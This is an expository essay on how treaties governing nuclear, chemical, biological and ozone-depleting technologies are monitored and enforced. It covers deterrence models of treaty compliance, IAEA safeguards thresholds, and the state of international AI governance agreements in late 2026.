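# International treaties on dangerous technologies: monitoring, sanctions and criteria for intervention

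## What a treaty on a dangerous technology must specify

International treaties on dangerous technologies limit what states may build, keep, trade or use. Existing treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers, and lately some governments, have proposed similar treaties for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Negotiators usually spend most of their effort on the limits, but much of the difficulty arises later, when one state suspects another of cheating and the two disagree about what happened, who may judge it and what other states may do in response.

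### Why enforcement is hard between states

Unlike people within a country, states have no legislature that can bind them without their agreement and no police that can act against an offender without its consent. A treaty binds only its parties, the states that have accepted it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard code on the subject, confirms that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by acquiring nuclear weapons.

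A treaty cannot rely on courts for enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to carry out its judgments. In practice, the other parties enforce the treaty themselves with the means they already have. They can cut trade, withhold aid, suspend their own obligations or, at the extreme, attack.

The need for consent also affects a treaty's terms. A government that thinks it might one day be accused of a violation will bargain for mild inspections and penalties, and it can refuse to join if it does not get them. Strict enforcement therefore makes wide membership harder to achieve, and the states whose membership matters most tend to have the most bargaining power.

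### The enforcement chain

Enforcement runs through six links, and a treaty can be strong at one and empty at the next.

1. The rule sets out what parties may not do. Some rules are easy to check: under the 2015 nuclear deal Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent and no further, which an inspector can measure. Others turn on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention permits dangerous germs in quantities that a peaceful use justifies, and two honest experts may disagree about that.
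2. Monitoring supplies the evidence. It may come from a party's own reports, from inspectors, or from other states' satellites and intelligence services. Diplomats use the word verification for the whole business of gathering this evidence and judging it.
3. Somebody must then make a finding of non-compliance, that is, decide that a party has failed to do what the treaty requires. Without an agreed judge, each side is left with its own accusation.
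4. Sanctions impose a cost short of violence, from the loss of a vote in the treaty body to a trade embargo.
5. Force is the last means of stopping a violator. Treaties on technology hardly ever authorise it themselves, so the question falls to the Charter of the United Nations (UN).
6. Withdrawal ends the obligation. It stands last in the list, but a party can use it at any point, including the moment when the evidence against it starts to look bad.

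### Six agreements that serve as evidence

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while every other party promised never to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of accounting, surveillance and inspection, to check that the other parties do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

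The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every party from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, confirmed in 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of the parties' declared stockpiles.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. It has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added some, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

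New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force in February 2011 and gave each side until February 2018 to reduce its deployed strategic nuclear warheads to 1,550. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised dialogue on nuclear risks in a joint declaration. However, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic at this stage.

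The 2015 Iran nuclear deal (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) was a political agreement, not a treaty, between Iran and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and in return the other countries lifted sanctions. The United States left in 2018. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections, through a rule called snapback, which restores them automatically unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted.

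The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined it. Parties report their own production and trade figures. A fund pays for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with states outside the agreement.

| Agreement | Inspections | Who judges a breach | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT with the IAEA | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons | IAEA Board of Governors (35 states) | Loss of IAEA assistance and privileges; report to the Security Council |
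| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, including short-notice ones at a party's request | OPCW Executive Council and the conference of all parties | Loss of treaty rights; collective measures; report to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Nobody; a party may complain to the Security Council | None of its own |
| New START (expired) | Yes, up to 18 a year for each side | Nobody; a joint commission discussed complaints | None; the other side could suspend or leave |
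| Iran nuclear deal | Yes, by the IAEA | A joint commission of the participants, then the Security Council | Return of the lifted sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol | No | The meeting of all parties, on a committee's advice | Cautions; loss of treaty privileges, including trade |

The Montreal Protocol's own bodies deal with violators. New START left each side to decide how to respond to violations, as might be expected in a treaty between two nuclear superpowers. Under the other four agreements, hard cases go to the Security Council.

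### The Security Council and the veto

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council's fifteen members may determine that a situation threatens the peace, and then order sanctions (Article 41) or authorise military force (Article 42). All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, including states that never joined the treaty in question. The Council is therefore the closest thing to an authority above states, although its power also rests on consent, since each state accepted the Charter when it joined the UN.

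A Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. It can also veto measures against a friendly state. The Council tightened sanctions on North Korea by unanimous votes from 2006 to 2017, but China and Russia vetoed the next round in May 2022.

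The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. The drafters of the UN Charter deliberately gave them a veto, because the great powers would not have joined without one and because ordering members to punish a great power would have meant ordering them into a world war.

### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of signing the UN Charter, the United States proposed removing the veto on matters of atomic energy. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution had created a commission to propose controls on it. Only the United States then had the bomb. In March a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal drafted an American position, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, including uranium mining, and license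 nations to carry out the harmless ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed no punishments and relied instead on warning. If a state seized the authority's plants on its soil, the others would see it and have time to react before that state had bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch insisted on penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Countries would face certain punishment for illegally possessing a bomb or material suitable for one, or for seizing a plant belonging to the authority. He proposed no change to the veto on other subjects. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control and punishment was working.

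Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward the reverse order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months; controls would follow, and the veto would stay. Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version:

- Soviet territory would have been open to foreign surveyors and managers while the Americans still held their bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build more whatever happened.
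- The United States could count on a comfortable majority in the UN of 1946. Without the veto, that majority could lawfully have ordered punishment of the Soviet Union, up to and including war.
- International ownership of mines and plants would have cut into a planned economy and a closed society.
- Stalin had put his own bomb project on a crash footing in August 1945 and had little wish to stop it.

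The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council, and in August 1949 it tested an atomic bomb.

It is hard to say how much of the refusal was due to the veto clause. The Soviet bomb project was already under way, and Stalin might well have rejected the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version too. Acheson thought the clause was a mistake. He argued that war was the only sure way to punish a great power, and that other states could decide whether to fight regardless of what a treaty said, so the clause only gave Moscow a reason to refuse. That objection still applies to any scheme that would punish the strongest states by majority vote. Baruch replied, reasonably, that a promise with no penalty behind it would give the states that kept it a false sense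 of security.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

No binding agreement between states limits the development of advanced AI or sets sanctions for a breach. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and provides no penalties. Everything governments have agreed since September 2026 is weaker than this convention.

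President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no other state is involved. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, objects that the companies themselves decide how far their oversight reaches.

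On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification. Twenty-two leaders, mostly of middle-sized powers, signed it, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, did not, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

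France followed on 9 November with a declaration that nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed, among them Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation where appropriate and to keep the means to shut their models down. National authorities would oversee compliance with safety standards, so each government would judge the companies in its own jurisdiction. For serious incidents, the signatories promise to share information and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The United States and China did not sign this declaration either, nor did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian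 Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the non-binding text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

In late September, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject SI or AI. By mid-November the channel was still not operational, and officials were relying on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes written comments to AFP in which the investor Stephen Wu asked what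 would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash?) and who would be at each end of the channel.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi asked for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that the technology must always remain under human control. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would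 monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, or which operations count as major. The agreement is a rule only in the loosest sense, without provisions for monitoring, sanctions or intervention.

A stricter agreement does not look close. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and VOA reports that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

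Autonomous weapons have had a negotiating forum for longer than any other part of AI, but it has produced no rules. The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, a power that only five states have in the Security Council. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. On 21 November the members settled for two more years to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres,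 who leaves office at the end of the year, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

The UN General Assembly will hold an informal session on responsible AI on 15 December, and governments will meet in May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, a UN scientific panel presented its preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

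The most concrete idea before the Assembly is Singapore's, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards that uses the IAEA as its reference point for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to start negotiations, Biometric Update reports. It is still undecided whether an international body or national governments would enforce such a convention. The Assembly can vote to start negotiations, and no single state can veto that vote. In 2016 it voted to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments adopted the treaty the following year, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

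## When breaking a treaty pays: detection, response and gain

In January 1961, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, Foreign Affairs published "After Detection—What?" by the American strategist Fred Iklé. Much of the debate on the ban was about whether instruments and inspectors could catch a secret test. Iklé thought that a government tempted to cheat would consider both how likely it was to get caught and what would happen next. If it expected to talk the others out of a response, or to evade or endure one, even excellent detection would not deter it.

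### What can follow detection

Iklé had worked out the argument a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He sorted the possible consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without a treaty, and measures that go further. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he expected little from world opinion because its memory is so short. Political and economic sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, since the injured country often has other plans that depend on the violator and may not want to spoil them over a past violation.

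The argument's most useful distinction is between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. Suppose a country catches its rival testing bombs and resumes its own tests. The rival is then about where it would have been without a treaty, and it keeps whatever it learned in secret. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the response has to leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. The violator knows that such a response would require the other country to pay for more arms and accept a more dangerous competition.

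Governments sometimes let violations pass. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably too far, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built another near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier silence had contributed to the decision to build there, according to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, claims that such silence is typical because Washington declines to act on known violations in order to protect the negotiating process.

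When a treaty has many parties, a violation may endanger only a few of them, and the rest then have little reason to respond. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

### A formula for deterrence

Simple arithmetic shows how detection and response combine. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats and nobody punishes it, and loses S if somebody does. Compliance counts as zero. Let p be the probability that others detect the cheating, and q the probability that detection leads to punishment in time to matter. The cheater then faces punishment with probability p × q, written pq, so cheating is worth (1 − pq)G − pqS on average. This is negative, and the threat deters, when

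pq > G / (G + S)

If G = 10 and S = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. A treaty with very good monitoring (p = 0.9) but a weak response (q = 0.2) has a pq of only 0.18, so it fails to deter violations. Deterrence succeeds, with a pq of 0.30, when monitors miss half of all violations (p = 0.5) but the parties usually act on those they find (q = 0.6). These numbers are only illustrative, as are those in the two further cases in the table.

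| Case | G | S | Threshold | pq | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitoring, weak response | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Weaker monitoring, firm response | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| The same treaty with a larger prize | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Restoration without punishment | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Yes |

The last row shows Iklé's point in numbers. When the response only restores the old balance, S is zero and the threshold is 1, so only certain detection and certain response remove the temptation to break the treaty. The row above it is especially relevant to dangerous technologies, because a weapon that could decide a war makes G very large. A penalty that works well for a fishing treaty may have no effect when the gain is that large.

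Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government. The formula also assumes that leaders care only about the average result, whereas a frightened leader may be deterred at much lower odds and a desperate one may not be deterred at all. It is mainly useful for showing where effort is wasted. For example, if q is close to zero, better satellites add almost nothing. The relevant p and q are the potential violator's own estimates, so the response to one violation also affects the next government's calculation.

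Monitors also sometimes accuse states that have done nothing wrong, which weakens deterrence because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), a study from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, includes this risk in a similar calculation. A state complies only if the expected value of complying, including the risk of a false accusation, exceeds the expected value of cheating. Without false accusations, this condition reduces to the formula above. If a complying state has a one in ten chance of suffering the same penalty of 30, the expected value of complying falls from zero to −3 and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.325, so the treaty that worked at 0.30 no longer deters cheating.

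The parties must therefore choose how much evidence to demand before they act. If they act on a hint, they catch most cheats but accuse many innocent parties, and waiting for proof has the opposite effect. Lippitz and Strait show that either extreme can leave cheating profitable, and that only a better monitoring system reduces both kinds of error. They also thought that inspections of suspected sites might deter cheating even if, as American officials expected, the Soviet Union would never let an inspector see a violation. A cheater that has to keep its weapons ready to hide gets less use out of them, which lowers G.

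### Repetition and delay

The formula treats cheating as a single bet, but treaties run for years, and the usual penalty for cheating is that the other parties stop complying too. Political scientists model this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating in any one round, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Xinyuan Dai notes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that this model has heavily influenced work on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

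Let T be what a state gets in each period while it cheats and the other side complies, R what it gets while both comply, and P what it gets once both have abandoned the treaty. T is the largest of the three and P the smallest. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose that the other side needs k periods to notice the cheating and then abandons the treaty for good. A complying state collects R in every period. A cheating state collects T for k periods and P for ever after. Adding up the two streams, with each later period discounted by a further factor of d, shows that compliance is at least as good when

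dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the illustrative payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. The minimum d is then 0.50 if detection takes one period, about 0.71 if it takes two and about 0.79 if it takes three. A government that values next year at 70 percent of this year would thus keep a treaty if monitors needed one year to notice a violation, but break it if they needed three. Governments that expect to lose power or go to war soon have a low d, so they are the first to be tempted to cheat when monitoring is slow.

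The threat in this model is the harshest of its kind, but carrying it out cuts the punishing side's own payoff from 3 to 1. Once a violation is detected, both sides would do better to forgive it and start again. A violator that foresees this has less to fear than the formula implies. Iklé saw the same weakness in sanctions.

### Breakout time

In the repeated game a late punishment still hurts. With some technologies it may be useless, because the forbidden capability protects its owner: few states would attack a country that has just acquired nuclear weapons. Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the decision to break the rules, to obtain the forbidden capability. To prevent the breakout itself, the other parties must satisfy a stricter condition:

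time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

The time needed to detect a violation, agree on a finding and make a response take effect all count, and diplomats control only some of these delays. Suppose, for illustration, that breakout takes 12 months, inspectors need 3 months to find the violation and the treaty body needs another 5 to agree on a finding. Sanctions that take 9 more months to hurt would take effect in month 17, after breakout. An air strike that takes 1 month to prepare could happen in month 9. Slow institutions can therefore leave force as the only response that is fast enough, even for governments that would have preferred sanctions.

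Negotiators can use faster reporting to shorten the time needed to detect and respond to a violation. They can also limit stockpiles and equipment, which lengthens the time a violator needs to gain from cheating because it has more left to build after it decides to cheat. The limits in the 2015 Iran deal were designed to do this. The Obama administration said the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

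The main naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930. Large warships met the timing condition almost automatically, because they took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would report them long before they sailed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives this example and also includes a model that limits the timing condition. In that model, a slow response does not by itself leave a state worse off under a treaty. A rival that can arm faster than the state can react has the same advantage without a treaty, so a treaty with perfect monitoring leaves the slow side no worse off and saves both sides money while it lasts. This holds only if the treaty has not slowed the response further. A state that closes its weapons plants and disbands their staff to comply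 may react more slowly than it would have without a treaty.

### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse monitoring that would satisfy everyone because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an attacker. Military spending took about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion, and two rivals that cut back equally could keep the same military balance for less. Fear of secret cheating is the common explanation for why they do not. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

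Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. In a slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep a deal if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ dλW − k

Here k is the cost of one round of secret arming, no longer a delay, and λ is the chance that the round succeeds. W is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the others caught and punished it. V is the joint saving from the deal, all of which could go to reward compliance. τ is the chance that the other side notices a round of arming that has not yet succeeded. The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward the state would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitors catch it earlier.

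The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This requirement rises when a state can arm faster or when success in arming would matter more. A country skilled in nuclear technology therefore needs closer monitoring than one new to it. For a skilled country, a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters far more when no state is allowed any.

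There is also a maximum level of monitoring, called the security requirement. The more the monitoring side learns about the other's bases, stocks and guards, the better it would do in a war, and beyond some point attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. If a state's own spies and satellites provide the minimum, a deal is possible without inspectors. Otherwise, the two sides need a level of inspection between the minimum and the maximum, and sometimes no such level exists.

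The gap between the two limits depends on the technology and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a weapon is small-scale work that could be done on many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit sites that hold other secrets. Monitoring is harder still when the equipment also has civilian uses, which suggests that advanced AI would not be easy to monitor. Secretive governments have more to lose from any given inspection than open ones.

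The evidence comes from three periods that, by Coe and Vaynman's count, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It kept obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, with plans to resume them once sanctions ended. Almost all of the obstructed visits were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. He had good reason to fear for his safety, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals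 as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the powers that had limited battleships could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Aircraft factories and conscripts could move quickly from civilian to military use, so limits on them required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing in the British guarantee it relied on against Germany.

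The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes closest to an experiment. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much in American factories. In a second round of talks from 1985, the Americans proposed close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones, and the two sides signed. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so the inspection rules were not the only thing that had changed. Coe and Vaynman attribute part of the Soviet shift to his government, which decided that the generals were mostly protecting their own incompetence.

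The cases show convincingly that governments have this fear and act on it. It is less clear how often the fear is the decisive obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. The Iraqi case also implies that a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of a violation, since a guilty state can cite security as easily as an innocent one.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the same problem for any successor to the Cold War treaties. One remedy is an international inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if states trust it to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq damaged that trust. Better sensors also help by reducing the need for inspectors. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, before satellites could count silos reliably. By 1972 they could,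 and similar talks produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements.

### Whether breaches are deliberate

Everything so far assumes a government that weighs up a violation and decides to commit it. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, thought this rarely happens and that most treaty failures have other causes. The text may be ambiguous, so each side reads it to suit itself. A government may sign in good faith but lack the money, staff or control over its own industry to do what it promised. Or the changes the treaty requires may take longer than planned.

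Ambiguity affects powerful and competent states too. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, while Congress insisted on a strict reading of the ABM Treaty. A legal unit in the Pentagon checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules and approved those that complied. It applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted a Soviet test on the same basis. They think nearly all the Soviet violations that the United States alleged each year were open to dispute in this way. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar.

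Governments also have reasons to comply besides fear of punishment. They negotiated the treaty to fit their interests, their officials work by rules, and they don't have time to reconsider every commitment every year. Since sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, Chayes and Chayes recommend that treaty bodies manage problems by clarifying the rules, settling disputes, helping weak governments and making each state's conduct more visible. Scholars call this approach the management school. Its founders admit that nobody can prove how well states comply overall, and they describe the general tendency to comply as a working assumption.

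*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high but rejects the management school's conclusion from it. In the paper's analogy, a school orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may still make few mistakes if it has switched to easier music, so counting its mistakes would wrongly suggest that rehearsals are useless. States may likewise comply without enforcement because they sign only treaties that they would have kept anyway.

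On this view, the key feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues find most arms treaties shallow. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let submarine-launched missiles increase. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for each side's total of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They judged even the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified it. In all these cases G, the gain from breaking the treaty, was small, so a small pq was enough to deter violations.

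Their model shows how quickly the need for enforcement grows as countries agree to deeper tariff cuts. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and the discount factor is 0.95. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to make both comply. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even a threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. World trade rules changed in line with the model in the 1990s, when governments removed more barriers and also ended the losing side's power to block a ruling against it.

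Downs and colleagues also point to the Washington Naval Treaty, which they call the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. The United States claimed that a clause on protection against air attack allowed the excess, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. Downs and colleagues wrongly include the battleship Yamato, which Japan laid down in 1937, after it had left the naval treaties. The violations are consistent with the view that battleships were easy to monitor, because spies could count ships but not weigh them, and the admiralties of the time thought that small excesses did not matter much.

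The selection argument is persuasive, and it weakens the claim that high compliance proves treaties work without penalties. But it fits poorly with the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, which were deep and carried hardly any penalties. Downs and colleagues discount these reductions, arguing that the Soviet system was disappearing and would have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible for the treaties of the early 1990s but less so for the INF Treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

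For a technology that could decide a war, the gain from cheating is large, and the enforcement school probably has the stronger argument. The management school still matters in individual cases, because punishment cannot make a government do what it is unable to do. Punishing an honest misreading of a treaty also reduces the benefit of complying, just as the false accusations that Lippitz and Strait considered do.

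### Why firm enforcement makes bargaining harder

Deep treaties may need strong enforcement, but the conditions that help states keep a treaty also make it harder for them to agree on its terms, as the American political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). When governments care about the future and expect a treaty to last, the threat of losing it deters cheating. But they will also have to live with its terms for a long time, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

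In another example with invented numbers, each side loses 2 for every year without an agreement, but a state that refuses to sign for one more year could win terms worth an extra 0.5 a year. If it expects the agreement to last two years, it would gain 1 and lose 2 by holding out, so it signs. If it expects the agreement to last twenty years, it would gain 10 for the same loss, so it holds out. The other side makes the same calculation, which prolongs the talks.

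High compliance and a scarcity of ambitious treaties could then have the same cause, since the treaties states would enforce most firmly are also the hardest to conclude. Negotiators can lower the stakes by agreeing to a short term or a date for renegotiation. New START, for instance, ran for ten years and was extended once, for five. The drawback of a short term is that a party near the end of a treaty has little left to lose by breaking it.

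## Monitoring nuclear, chemical and biological commitments

Whether monitors can catch a cheater depends first on how the rule is defined. An inspector at a nuclear fuel plant finds the same powder, pellets and steel drums whether or not the state wants a bomb. Inspectors can check a ban on bombs only once it has been translated into amounts they can weigh and intervals at which they must visit. The IAEA has done this more fully than any other treaty body.

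### Kilograms and weeks

Safeguards start from the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is 25 kg of that isotope. The figures allow for material a bomb maker would lose in processing, so they are not critical masses.

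Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when inspectors lost access to it in June 2025. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

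Some critics think the thresholds are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, but in the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less and that the IAEA should cut its thresholds to about an eighth. That would catch smaller thefts, but it would also require measurements that large plants cannot make, as the accounting example below shows.

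The IAEA sets timeliness goals, the intervals within which inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material. It bases these goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
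| The same, as oxide or another compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Nearly seven weeks after Israel first attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) sent Iran a letter reminding it of the one-month goal. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the state has already built and tested its workshops and made all the non-nuclear parts. However, they leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

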